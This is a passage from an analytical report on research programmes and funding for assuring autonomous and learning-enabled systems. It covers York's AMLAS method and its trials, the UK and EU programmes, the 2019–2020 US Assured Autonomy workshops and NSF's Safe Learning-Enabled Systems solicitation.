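Kelly listed 14 barriers to assurance, from the handover of control to the investigation of accidents. York planned to work on them from the bottom up, through demonstrator projects in which other organisations tried to assure particular machines. The first five projects covered care robots, construction machinery, factory robots, road vehicles and a system for managing medication in an intensive care unit in Derby.

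The University of York's *Up to £500,000 awards available for demonstrator projects* (2018) invited bids for up to ten more demonstrator projects. The university's *£1.2 million invested in research to build trust and confidence* (2019) reported that five teams shared just over £1.2 million. These sums are small beside DARPA's $17.5 million for Assured Autonomy in 2019 alone. York's best-known product is a method that anyone can follow with their own tools, and York did not try to build a complete set of its own.

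### How AMLAS works

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for building a safety case while engineers develop a learning-enabled component. Many of its examples involve a car that must recognise pedestrians at a crossing.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Main evidence | Pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
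| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component | List of allocated requirements | At 50 metres from the crossing, identify people on or near it in their correct position |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable targets | Targets, and results of expert review or simulation | Detect people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements, collection log and validation results | Images taken from the height of the car's camera, in every kind of light the car will meet |
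| 4. Learning | Train several models and choose one | Development log and internal test results | If bright sunlight causes errors, collect more sunny images |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently, or prove properties of it | Verification log and results | Test it on difficult images that the developers have never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and prepare for errors | Integration results and a log of expected errors | If the light becomes too poor, return control to the driver |

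Every stage also has a template for part of the argument. Engineers fill in the claims, attach the evidence and justify choices such as the type of model. The six parts together form the safety case for the component. If engineers find a problem at a later stage, they return to an earlier one.

In the second stage, engineers must replace an everyday idea with something a computer can measure. "Correct position" might become a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent too large in any dimension. The method requires engineers to validate these targets before relying on them, because the translation may be wrong.

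The problem of combinations recurs at the data stage. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that has to recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Engineers can search the data for combinations with no examples, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They will seldom fill every gap, so they have to explain why the remaining ones are acceptable.

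They also divide the data into three sets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second, while a separate team keeps the third hidden until the model is ready for release. If the developers knew that the model had failed on a particular image of a child behind a bus, they could train it to recognise that child without making it better at recognising other half-hidden children.

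The last stage allows for a model that is often wrong. In one example, the model is right on about 80 per cent of individual camera frames, and the car acts on the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Voting doesn't help if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five frames.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and mainly models that finish learning before use. Regulators or the engineers responsible for the whole system set the acceptable level of risk, which AMLAS takes as an input. A team can follow every step and show that its model performs at 93 per cent, but the method does not establish whether 93 per cent is safe enough. It also largely excludes continued learning in service, the hardest problem in the 2016 review.

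### Who has used it

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the Swedish team of Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS in full to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. They believed that nobody outside York had used AMLAS so fully before. They made the task as easy as they could, with a single-lane country road on a clear day, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case was still large, because AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of documentation.

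SMIRK's radar detects anything the car would hit within four seconds, which at top speed means a stationary object within about 78 metres. A neural network then classifies whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. SMIRK can fail dangerously in two ways. It may miss a pedestrian, though the driver can still brake, or it may brake for no reason, which the driver cannot counteract.

On the hidden test images, the network by itself produced false detections within 80 metres at a rate of 0.21 per cent per image, about twice the permitted 0.1 per cent. The team had planned for this with a second network, which rejects images unlike the training data and cut the rate to 0.015 per cent. It also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres about 18-fold, from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent. That was still within the limit of 7 per cent, so the system passed. Because AMLAS requires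 the team to record its targets and results, an outsider can see and dispute this trade-off between false detections and missed pedestrians.

The targets are easier to question. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent accuracy figure from an illustration in the York guidance, then checked in simulation that it suited their system. An overall figure can also conceal weak performance in cases that matter on a real street, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked car. In the team's internal test data, the complete system missed 24 per cent of partly hidden pedestrians, but these pedestrians appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of the images and so barely affected the total.

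The simulator also limited the evidence. The objects SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones, boxes and spheres. A system that does not brake for a cone may still brake for a statue or a life-size advertisement.

In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) tested the method in health care by going through it with two companies, in three one-hour workshops each. One company's software helps radiologists decide which women to recall after a mammogram, and the other's predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care.

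Both companies already collected much of the evidence that AMLAS requires, but they tended to treat good performance figures as proof of safety, without tracing each figure back to a hazard in the clinic. A screening program could, for example, be accurate on average but perform poorly for one group of patients. Laher and colleagues judged AMLAS clearly useful but wanted extra guidance for health care, including when to involve clinicians.

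That verdict is less independent than the Swedish one because staff of both companies co-wrote the paper, as did Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote AMLAS. The companies also discussed the method without building a safety case with it. Laher, then at NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, told the University of York that its programme had explained how to assure such software as well as what to do. This is good evidence that practitioners found AMLAS helpful, but neither study reports that a regulator approved a product because of it.

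### The public programme

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes EPSRC, went on to fund a larger programme with a broader subject. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* puts the budget of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme at £33 million. A hub run by the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London coordinated six research groups, or nodes:

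| Node | Lead university |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | York |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Leicester |
| Security | Lancaster |

The programme began as a proposal in EPSRC's Big Ideas initiative. In its announcement, UKRI did not explain why it chose these six subjects, or mention the 2014 strategy or the foundation's review. The security and governance nodes cover matters that York's programme had largely left aside, but these are obvious subjects for any such programme. Radu Calinescu, a co-author of AMLAS, also led the resilience node, and Lane's university led the trust node. None of this is evidence that either agenda shaped the public programme.

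According to the University of Southampton, the hub wanted systems that were both "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". Those aims can conflict, because research that makes patients more willing to accept a care robot may do harm if the robot does not deserve their confidence. A verifiability node and a trust node in the same programme could in principle check each other's results.

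No independent evaluation of the programme seems to be public. *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), a brochure from the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, describes a closing event at which the impact director listed the programme's achievements. Greater acceptance of autonomy in health care came first, followed by work on regulation, public engagement and creative projects with disabled people. Acceptance is a measure of trust and does not show that any system became safer. The brochure was also publicity for the programme. An evaluator would need to know which systems or rules had changed and whether they would have changed without the programme.

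### York after 2023

The University of York's programme ended in 2023. Its page, *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, reports 26 demonstrators, 169 peer-reviewed papers, more than 1,000 people trained and contributions to 14 research, regulatory and standards publications. The contributions to publications are the most relevant to practice, although a contribution may be anything from a comment on a draft to a chapter. York also says that the demonstrators influenced changes to regulation, but the page does not identify them.

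The foundation and the university continued their collaboration in April 2024 by opening the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a £10 million partnership. Its three research priorities are assurance after deployment, autonomy designed around people, and governance. The first, a form of continual assurance, addresses the problem that AMLAS did not resolve.

Public funding followed the charity's grant when UKRI chose York as one of 16 universities to host new doctoral centres in AI. According to the University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy* (2024), the first 12 students were due that September, and two private donors added £2 million for scholarships. The foundation's review may therefore also have indirectly influenced public funding that its authors had no say in. It led to a grant that built up a research group, which was then in a strong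 position to win that funding.

The centre has also moved beyond robots. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* notes that its director, John McDermid, helped review the British government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models.

### The European roadmaps

In Europe, organisations that hoped to receive funding were more closely involved in writing the research agenda. The robotics association euRobotics, which represents companies and research organisations, drew up a strategic research agenda with the European Commission. Clark told Lane and Buckingham that Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme, would build on the challenges in that agenda and commit up to €700 million to robotics by 2020. The previous research programme had spent €485 million, of which Britain won more than €80 million, or about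 a sixth.

The association also published a more detailed roadmap. The December 2015 edition, which is in the reading list of the foundation's review, names in its title the two Horizon 2020 funding topics it was written for, ICT-25 and ICT-26. This shows that the roadmap had a formal place in the funding process. It does not show whether the agenda shaped the Commission's plans or the reverse, because the Commission helped to set the agenda and may have written some of its own plans into it.

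The arrangement helps because manufacturers know which problems stop them from selling robots and are more likely to use results they asked for. But companies and laboratories that help to choose the topics can then apply for the grants. They also have mixed motives about dependability. A manufacturer that cannot get a robot certified has good reason to want better assurance methods, but less reason to support tests that would make its products easy to compare with a competitor's, or research that might lead to stricter rules. The €700 million covered robotics as a whole, so it does not show which of these motives prevailed.

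The British foundation separated the roles more clearly, commissioning the review from one group and giving the money to another. But its £10 million grant could pay only for a method and some trials, and was too small to develop the robots themselves.

The EU also funded assurance research through a training network for doctoral students, which Kelly described as linking York with Fraunhofer in Kaiserslautern, the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse and KU Leuven in Belgium. Every student had supervisors from two institutions. The students' subjects included safety arguments for machine learning and ways to move a safety case from design time to run time, which was also the aim of DARPA's work on dynamic assurance.

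## The US national workshops of 2019 and 2020

Most of the earlier US agendas served a single sector, such as defence or aviation. In 2019 two groups of federal officials asked researchers to write one that covered every use of autonomy. Both groups belong to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which US agencies coordinate their computing research. One deals with robots and autonomous systems, and the other with computers that control physical equipment. The Computing Community Consortium, part of the Computing Research Association (CRA), sponsored three workshops in response. Ufuk Topcu, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the organising committee.

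The workshops were meant to identify the obstacles to assuring autonomy, the research needed to overcome them, and the gaps in support for that research, according to NITRD's supplement to the president's budget for fiscal year 2021. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series* page adds that the research needs would be near-term, mid-term and long-term. The October 2020 report can be judged against these aims.

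### From discussion to findings

The first workshop was held in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 and 17 October 2019 to identify problems. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* lists seven panels of 45 minutes or an hour, with small-group discussions between them. The second workshop was held in Phoenix on 20 and 21 February 2020. According to CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #2*, participants looked for existing methods and current research that could solve the problems raised in Arlington, and the workshop ended with a writing session.

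The third workshop took place online on 29 July 2020 and lasted about five hours. The timetable in CRA's *Assured Autonomy #3* allowed small groups half an hour to discuss the 13 main findings, or a little over two minutes per finding, and set aside another half hour for the recommendations. Participants can't have changed much in that time, although some also commented on drafts.

The Arlington notes, *Panel Summaries and Notes* (Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues, 2020), trace some findings to the people who raised them. A verification panel expected engineers to keep verifying a system throughout its life, and this became the finding that assurance is not "once and for all". Matthew Johnson of the University of West Florida told another panel that "no autonomy is an island", and the final report quotes the phrase.

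Medicine largely dropped out along the way. Julian Goldman, of Massachusetts General Hospital, described a pump that gives a patient a dose of painkiller when someone presses a button. A nurse monitors the patient's blood oxygen from a desk, but many of the alarms are false. If a relative presses the button while the patient sleeps, the nurse may assume that the next alarm is false too and arrive too late. Goldman proposed a pump that stops by itself when two separate signals both show trouble. The verification panel concluded more broadly that not using autonomy can also lead to deaths. It cited an estimate of 210,000 to 440,000 deaths a year from preventable medical errors, though Goldman called the data "very soft".

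Health care was on the programme of the first two workshops, but none of the report's use cases is about medicine. The use cases cover air taxis, spaceflight, smart cities, road vehicles and recycling robots. Topcu and colleagues admit that the selection is biased towards the interests of some of the participants.

### Who took part

CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Report Released* (2020) credits the workshop report to more than 100 members of the research community, but the report's table of participants has 75 names. The organisers also held separate panels and consulted other experts, which may account for the difference.

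Of the 75 people listed, 39 came from universities or their laboratories and 27 from the federal government. Only three came from companies: Rockwell Collins, the software firm Galois and OpenAI. The others were four CRA staff, one person from a trade association and Goldman. The table lists nobody from a car maker. It places Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn at Iowa State University, but the Phoenix programme lists Wongpiromsarn under the self-driving car company nuTonomy. The table also lists nobody from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration, which would have to approve autonomous aircraft and medical devices.

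The mix of attendees also changed between meetings. Federal employees made up nearly half of those in Arlington, near many of their offices, but only three of the 37 people in Phoenix. Officials therefore played a large part in describing the problems in Arlington, while academics did most of the matching of problems to research in Phoenix. This division makes sense if academics know best what their methods can do, but it meant that few people in Phoenix could say whether an agency would fund a method or a manufacturer would use it.

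### The 13 findings

Topcu grouped the findings when presenting the report. The grouping below is similar but classifies the call to rethink assurance as a claim about technology.

| Subject | Findings |
|---|---|
| Technology | Autonomous systems have many kinds of vulnerability. Open environments make the technical problems harder. Assurance depends on context and has to be renewed. Assurance needs a major rethink. Researchers need ways to measure progress and gaps. |
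| Society | No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance. The goal is to strengthen people's abilities. Autonomy is a social and economic opportunity as well as a challenge. The public will perceive it, and feel its effects, unevenly. |
| Organisation | The problems need several disciplines. Closer ties between researchers, industry, regulators and the public would speed up progress. Education and training need rethinking. The country needs a research strategy for assurance. |

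Several of these are too general to guide a decision about funding. Four have clearer consequences.

An assurance argument holds only in its intended context. Signe Redfield, of the Naval Research Laboratory, illustrated this at the Arlington workshop by comparing research robots with military ones. A research robot typically runs for about two hours at a time, its makers modify it often, and its failures have minor consequences. A military robot may have to run for months, and its mistakes can be catastrophic. A hundred successful two-hour trials in a laboratory are little evidence of how a robot will perform in the hundredth hour of a continuous mission.

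Topcu and colleagues want every assurance argument to come with a statement of what it does not guarantee and how sensitive it is to changes in its context. Suppose engineers have shown that a delivery robot stops safely on dry pavement. If rain reduces its braking by a third, its stopping distance grows by half. The argument still holds if the robot normally keeps twice the distance it needs, but not if it keeps only 10% more than it needs. A bare statement that the robot is safe on dry pavement would not distinguish these two cases.

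Another finding is that engineers cannot simply reuse existing assurance practice. The best evidence concerns code coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have run. The aviation software standard DO-178C uses it to expose inadequate testing. If a program sounds a horn below 800 feet, for example, testers need at least one case below that height and one above it to run both branches. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single test image can run all of its code. Humphrey and colleagues point out that such a test can satisfy the coverage measure while revealing almost nothing about whether the network classifies images correctly.

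This shows that one important measure fails, but it does not justify discarding everything else. Topcu and colleagues recommend formal methods, run-time enforcement and standards that already existed in 2020, such as UL 4600, which sets out how to argue that an autonomous vehicle is safe enough. Their recommendations are closer to extending existing practice than to replacing it. The FAA later took a similar view of learned AI, keeping its existing regulations and looking for new ways to show compliance.

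The third consequential finding is that researchers cannot tell how much progress they are making. In 2014, a group that included Redfield listed 26 research challenges in verification. Five years later, it was still adding challenges faster than anyone solved them. There was also no agreement on how reliable self-driving cars must be. Todd Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, compared opinions that ranged from twice as reliable as human drivers, for Elon Musk, to 1,000 times, for Intel's subsidiary Mobileye. If reliability means deaths per mile, then by RAND's formula the cars would have to drive 550 million miles without a death to demonstrate the first and 275 billion to demonstrate the second, which is about as far as all US drivers together travel in a month.

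To measure progress, Topcu and colleagues asked for benchmarks, test facilities and a catalogue of what existing methods can do. A group in Arlington had discussed a public contest in which one team would build an autonomous system and another would try to make it unsafe. An attacker with no limits would always win, so the organisers would have to specify what counts as a fair attack. Redfield doubted that anyone present could write such a specification, even for avoiding obstacles. A second difficulty was that companies that had succeeded with formal methods were reluctant to reveal the faults they had found. The final recommendations do not assign anyone to build a benchmark.

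The last of the four is that the United States had no coordinated approach to assurance and no national research programme on it. The evidence better supports the claim about a national programme than the claim about coordination. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme was under way, and the panels knew about it. NITRD's supplement lists joint work by several agencies on certifying aircraft with autonomous functions, and the two groups that requested the workshops exist to coordinate such research. But no programme covered the whole subject, and most of the federal money went to particular missions.

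The people who had tried to coordinate defence research confirmed this. Redfield's group had no funding of its own. Craig Lennon of the Army Research Laboratory said there was no "giant pot of money" for assurance and that those who controlled budgets would have to give it priority. The Department of Defense working group had planned to finish its follow-on roadmap in June 2016, but in October 2019 Lennon was still describing efforts to create one. Its draft goals now included protecting people and property during tests, which had not been among the five goals of 2015.

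### Proof for one part, statistics for another

The report describes nine challenge areas. The first, safety and verification, has the most definite technical agenda.

It begins with a shortage of requirements precise enough to check. Wongpiromsarn had shown the Arlington workshop a video of a self-driving car in Singapore. Even at quiet times the car had to break traffic rules, for instance by crossing a solid line to get past an illegally parked vehicle. A requirement to obey every rule would leave it stuck. Engineers therefore have to rank the rules, so that the car will cross a line rather than hit a cyclist. Driving tests also rely on an unwritten assumption that the candidate is at least 16 and has some judgement, which engineers can't make about a car.

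Topcu and colleagues compared shared requirements to the data sets used in machine learning. If researchers agreed on precise requirements, they could test rival methods against them, and regulators would find it easier to adopt the results. The group also favoured deterministic systems, because a consistent response helps investigators trace a failure to its cause, but some situations may call for a system that takes adjustable risks to perform better.

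A single verification method is unlikely to cover a whole machine. In a hospital robot that carries medicines along a corridor, for example, the control software works with quantities such as speed and distance, and engineers may be able to prove that the robot always stops in time if it receives a warning at least 3 metres before a person. The warnings come from a neural network that processes camera images, so the evidence for them has to be statistical. Tests might show, for instance, that the network misses a person in 0.1 per cent of images.

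The hospital needs to know how often the robot will hit somebody, and neither result answers that. The proof is about encounters, while the statistic is about images. Suppose the camera takes ten images as the robot approaches a person, and one detection is enough. If the network's errors are unrelated, the chance that it misses the person in all ten is

$$0.001^{10} = 10^{-30}$$

If whatever hides the person in one image, such as a white gown against a white wall, also hides them in the other nine, the chance remains 0.001. The proof and the test result are the same in both cases, but with 1,000 encounters a day, the robot would fail about once a day in the second case and practically never in the first.

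The controller also affects what the camera captures. A robot that keeps close to the wall to leave room for beds will meet more people stepping out of doorways, often less than 3 metres away. Test images taken from the middle of the corridor would include few such encounters. Engineers who change the controller may therefore have to retest the network, even if the network is unchanged.

The assume-guarantee reasoning in the 2015 defence strategy works when each component's guarantee either holds or does not. Here, one guarantee is certain under its assumptions and the other holds most of the time. Topcu and colleagues called for investment in methods that combine these two kinds of guarantee into one for the whole system, but they did not propose a method. In the meantime, they suggested containing the unverified part and checking its outputs, as run-time assurance does.

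They also wanted engineers to replace the sequence "design, verify, and deploy", in which verification ends before use begins, with continual assurance, a cycle of provisional verification, repeated checks and redesign. DARPA had begun funding research on continual assurance three years earlier, but the report recommends it for autonomy in general.

The cycle does not specify how much work each change requires. Koopman, who sat on the verification panel, said that engineers need only re-examine the parts of a safety case that a change affects. This works well when they replace a brake but less well when they retrain a neural network, because retraining may change any part of its behaviour. Heat and limited power also restrict how much checking a small robot can do while operating.

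Some missions leave no time to complete the cycle. The proposed Europa Lander would have about 20 days on an icy moon of Jupiter to choose a site, dig about 10 centimetres deep and analyse at least three samples. Each day spent waiting for instructions would use up about 5 per cent of the mission. The lander would have to detect a failed assumption and respond on its own, so before launch engineers would have to verify how it responds.

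### The certification dilemma

Certification, another of the nine areas, faces what Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma. Operators cannot deploy an autonomous system widely without proper assurance, but assurance cannot be complete until the system is in wide use. RAND had found the same problem in its calculations about self-driving cars, and the workshop report extends it to any safety-critical use of autonomy.

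The report's proposed solution is for regulators to take calculated risks. It does not set out a procedure, but a regulator of delivery drones, for example, could first allow flights over farmland, as Thurling had suggested at NASA's 2016 workshop. After 30,000 flights without a crash, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate was below 1 in 10,000 flights. It might then allow flights over a suburb and repeat the count there.

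This procedure conflicts with the finding that assurance depends on context. Farmland has few power lines, balconies or children, so 30,000 safe flights there do not show that the rate will stay below 1 in 10,000 in the suburb. Each expansion would rest partly on old evidence and partly on a judgement about how much the new place differs from the old one. Starting on farmland is still better than starting in the suburb, and the authority can keep the first group of drones in the suburb small.

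Topcu and colleagues came closest to applying the idea when they discussed COVID-19. Drones could have delivered groceries to people at high risk, but the FAA limited such services to participants in a pilot programme. They considered the agency's concern justified, but warned that people would never get the full benefit if researchers and companies could not test ways of assuring the drones, and they saw an opportunity for the FAA to explore wider testing. Air taxis face a similar obstacle, because the business may depend on a few remote pilots supervising many aircraft, and in 2020 there was no way to get such an operation approved.

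Someone must also be accountable when calculated risks lead to losses. If the law protects manufacturers from liability, they have less reason to make their products safe. If certification is expensive, small companies with good technology may be unable to afford it. American car makers certify their own vehicles, and the government mostly investigates computer faults after an incident. In the Arlington notes, Danette Allen of NASA predicted that regulation would come only after a catastrophe. She expected the catastrophe within five to ten years and the regulation five to ten years after that.

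### Where the other areas meet

Much of the rest of the report covers security, human-system integration, ethics, privacy, social effects and governance. Topcu and colleagues argue that researchers cannot solve the problems in these areas separately, and an example from Humphreys shows why.

A self-driving car needs to pass a bus that has stopped at a green light and may be hiding a pedestrian. The car could crawl past, or it could request camera images from a vehicle across the street that has a clear view. Sharing images makes the street safer, but a hostile sender could supply false ones, so safety then depends on security. Raw video is harder to fake than a short message giving the pedestrian's position, but it also shows the pedestrian's face, so protecting privacy makes the security problem harder. Humphreys expected safety to take priority. Heather Roff, of the Johns Hopkins University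 Applied Physics Laboratory, questioned whether engineers had to choose, since they might design for both from the start. John Launchbury of Galois suggested deleting the data after a few seconds, once the car no longer needs it.

The report calls security a necessary condition for assured autonomy, since a system that attackers can take over will not behave as its assurance case predicts. Howard Shrobe, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stressed that much of the software in an autonomous vehicle comes from elsewhere. Researchers have found vulnerabilities in image-processing libraries that machine-learning programs load, so a program can be vulnerable even if its own code is flawless. Attackers can also corrupt training data or design images that fool a classifier. Work by Miroslav Pajic, of Duke University, on groups of vehicles driving close together suggested that authenticating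 only 20 per cent of their messages was enough to expose an attacker or keep the damage small.

The panel on people and machines argued that greater autonomy does not reduce a system's need for cooperation. Unlike a drill, a machine that chooses its own route through a building has to tell people nearby where it is going and recognise when it needs help. Nancy Cooke, of Arizona State University, and her fellow panellists complained that engineers often add such abilities as a last resort. They wanted funders to require every research team to include a specialist in human-system integration. This is one of the most practical proposals from the workshops, because a funder could easily add it to its next solicitation. The report itself recommends interdisciplinary teams only in general terms.

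For social effects, the report distinguishes harms from wrongs, which violate somebody's legal rights, and from offences against custom. Driverless lorries could put drivers out of work without violating any right, while shareholders and other road users benefit. An assessment that looked only for legal violations would miss the drivers' loss. Recycling robots may not make sorting waste safer for people, even though those who do it now are injured at twice the industry's average rate. The tasks that robots can do are also the easiest and safest ones for people, so a company that automates those first may save money and leave its staff with the dangerous work.

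These examples support the case for involving several disciplines, but they are less useful as a research agenda. The sections on ethics, privacy and society contain many questions about values but few that a research team could finish answering, and they give no way of deciding which trade-off to study first.

### The education survey

The report's only new quantitative evidence about priorities is a survey on education in aerospace autonomy. The survey later appeared in the conference paper *Transforming Aerospace Autonomy Education and Research* by Cummings, Morgansen and colleagues (2021). Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, was also one of the workshop organisers.

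The survey drew 132 responses, divided roughly equally between universities, industry and government. Between 80 and 90 per cent of those from industry and government saw an urgent and critical need for graduates with a background in autonomy. Only 30 per cent of them were confident that new recruits were prepared for such careers. Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic, whereas the employers were more concerned about safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification.

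Industry and government together supplied about 88 responses, so the 30 per cent represents roughly 26 people at most. People who care about autonomy are more likely to answer a survey about it, which may have raised the share who saw an urgent need. Small numbers alone cannot explain the gap between 80 or 90 per cent and 30 per cent. The difference over topics is harder to interpret, because employers may want universities to teach certification or may only be naming the problems that trouble them most at work. A university could reasonably teach the mathematics of machine learning and leave companies to teach their own certification procedures.

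Topcu and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a trained workforce might be the most important need, and they extended the result to autonomy in general. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), later named safety assurance and workforce development as the two most critical gaps in its field. This suggests that the problem persisted, but it is not an independent check, because the eight task force members who wrote the paper included Natasha Neogi and Allen, who had attended the 2019 and 2020 workshops, and Kristi Morgansen, who had co-written the survey paper.

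### A network of institutes

Topcu and colleagues proposed a network of institutes that would carry out the research together. The institutes would bring in disciplines that engineers usually treat as marginal, strengthen ties between universities, companies and agencies, and give the public and policymakers an objective source of information. Oden Institute's *More Voices Needed to Design Autonomous Systems 'We Can Trust'* (2020), a news item from Topcu's university, calls the network the core recommendation. It adds that the network would eventually develop a framework for regulation and quality assurance, a task the report does not give it.

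A network suits some of the problems. Combining proof with statistics needs specialists in both, and a single grant seldom pays for a shared test facility. Institutes could also maintain benchmarks after a four-year programme ends. But the report does not explain why institutes would do better than larger grants to existing groups or a programme like DARPA's, with targets and competing teams. It also does not specify how many institutes there should be, whether each should specialise in a sector or a method, or who would judge their work. An institute that depends on funding for autonomy might find it hard to tell the public that a system should not be built.

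The other recommendations are broader. Researchers should recognise that the challenges depend on each other and should develop a holistic view of them. Educators should match their priorities to the needs of industry and government, teach across disciplines and attract a more diverse group of students. It would be hard to tell whether anyone had followed the advice to researchers, since almost any research team could claim to take a holistic view.

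CRA's page for the third workshop says that the workshop "created a roadmap", but the published report does not order the work, as a roadmap in the sense used here would. It does not sort research needs into near, middle and long term, and it gives no dates or costs. It also does not rank the needs, apart from its remark about the workforce and a few references to bottlenecks or pressing needs. The National Research Council's 2014 study of aviation at least divided its eight projects into two groups, and DARPA's programme set a target for each phase.

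The missing funding analysis is a more serious omission, because the government had asked for it. To identify gaps in support, the organisers would have had to list what each agency was funding and compare that with the nine challenge areas. Lennon said in Arlington that his group had tried to break down its own challenges by who paid for what. The workshop report contains no such list, so officials cannot tell from it whether new money should go to verification or security, or which agency should spend it.

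Topcu and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism by calling the report "an invitation - not a final statement". This defence has some merit, since people from so many fields might have found it easier to agree on a broad picture than on a ranking, and a premature ranking could have reflected who happened to attend. With three company employees on the list, the organisers had little basis for estimating what industry needed first. Still, funders need to know what they are being asked to pay for, and the report postponed that question. NITRD's groups had requested advice on research, but the report largely asked NITRD and CRA to set up a working group that would define the network's purpose and structure and then campaign for its creation.

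Topcu's slides listed two possible next steps. One was to build support for assured autonomy among researchers. The other, written with a question mark, was to include the topic in a future version of the National Robotics Initiative, a research programme shared by several federal agencies.

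## US civilian funding after the 2020 report

The 2020 workshop report asked for a working group to design a network of institutes and campaign for it, but nobody seems to have formed the group. Topcu's slides from May 2021 still present the network as the main recommendation but do not mention the group. The network does not seem to have found a sponsor either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still urged a unified national effort on AI in physical machines, which suggests that no national network existed by then.

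### The end of the robotics initiative

Topcu's slides had also raised the possibility of including assured autonomy in a fourth National Robotics Initiative. There was some reason for hope, because the initiative had itself grown out of a research roadmap, according to *National Robotics Initiative 3.0* (Wright, 2021). Topcu presented the slides to researchers funded by the initiative and posted them on 4 May 2021. The first deadline for the third version had passed the day before, so a fourth version would have been the next chance to include assurance in the call.

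*National Robotics Initiative 3.0*, a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation (NSF), lists six sponsoring agencies, including NASA and the Department of Transportation, and expected awards of $12.5 million to $14.1 million a year. Its main subject was how to integrate robotic technologies, rather than how to show that the resulting systems are safe. Research on safety and trust could still fit the call, which names "ethical operation and trust" among the challenges that robots raise, and the National Institutes of Health wanted work on the safety of robots in people's homes.

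The initiative did not have a fourth version. The call had scheduled a new round every February, but the initiative ended in May 2022, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems. Over 12 years, the agencies had spent more than $250 million on over 300 projects, according to NSF's *NRI Sunset Announcement*.

The replacement, Foundational Research in Robotics, accepts proposals on almost any basic question in robotics. Assurance researchers can apply, but they compete with all other robotics researchers, and the announcement does not mention assurance. The 2020 report cannot have influenced the decision to create the programme, because NSF was already accepting proposals in August 2020, two months before the report appeared.

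### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The closest thing to a civilian assurance programme came from another part of NSF. In February 2023 the agency published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a solicitation written with the philanthropic partners Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Michael Littman, an NSF official, told Federal News Network that the programme aimed to produce software that stays safe as it adapts to new data. It would borrow principles from bridge and aeroplane engineering.

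The solicitation required evidence about the whole system, from its sensors to its actions, not just a high score for one component. Every proposal had to cover six points, which the table applies to a hypothetical robot that sprays fruit trees while people work nearby.

| What applicants had to do | Example for the orchard robot |
|---|---|
| Describe the learned components and justify them | A neural network finds people in camera images, because nobody can write rules for every posture |
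| State in plain English what safety means for the whole system, precisely enough to check | The robot hits a person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters |
| Explain why that property is critical | A collision could break someone's leg |
| List the assumptions about the environment | It is daylight, and nobody moves faster than 2 m/s |
| Provide at least partly automated ways to establish how far the property holds | A proof that the brakes work in time, combined with statistical tests of the network |
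| Validate these methods rigorously | Thousands of simulated encounters, then trials with moving dummies in a real orchard |

By RAND's formula, supporting the claim in the second row with 95 per cent confidence through testing alone would take about 300,000 encounters without a collision, far more than a small research team could run in an orchard. The solicitation allowed empirical evidence as well as proof, and stated that verifying a learned component for every possible input might be impossible.

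NSF also excluded projects that made a system safer only by making it more accurate, because many researchers could otherwise have relabelled ordinary machine learning as safety research. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers too. That narrowed the problem to something a small team could attempt, but Topcu and colleagues had called security a necessary condition for assurance and warned against studying the two separately. In the orchard example, a team could satisfy all six points and still leave the robot's radio link unsecured.

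NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. The larger projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The philanthropies could watch the review of proposals, but only NSF chose which ones to fund.

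NSF announced 11 projects totaling $10.9 million in the first round, slightly more than planned. A Princeton team proposed a supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes when necessary, which is a form of run-time assurance. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to look for rare but realistic traffic scenes that make self-driving software fail, then use them to improve it. Two projects, one at Harvard and one led from UCLA, were about generative AI.

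A second round followed in 2024. The solicitation had offered money only for 2023 and 2024, and NSF did not renew the programme. NSF has since archived the programme's page, but this does not show that the programme ended early. The longest second-round projects could run until about 2028.

### Where the programme's ideas came from

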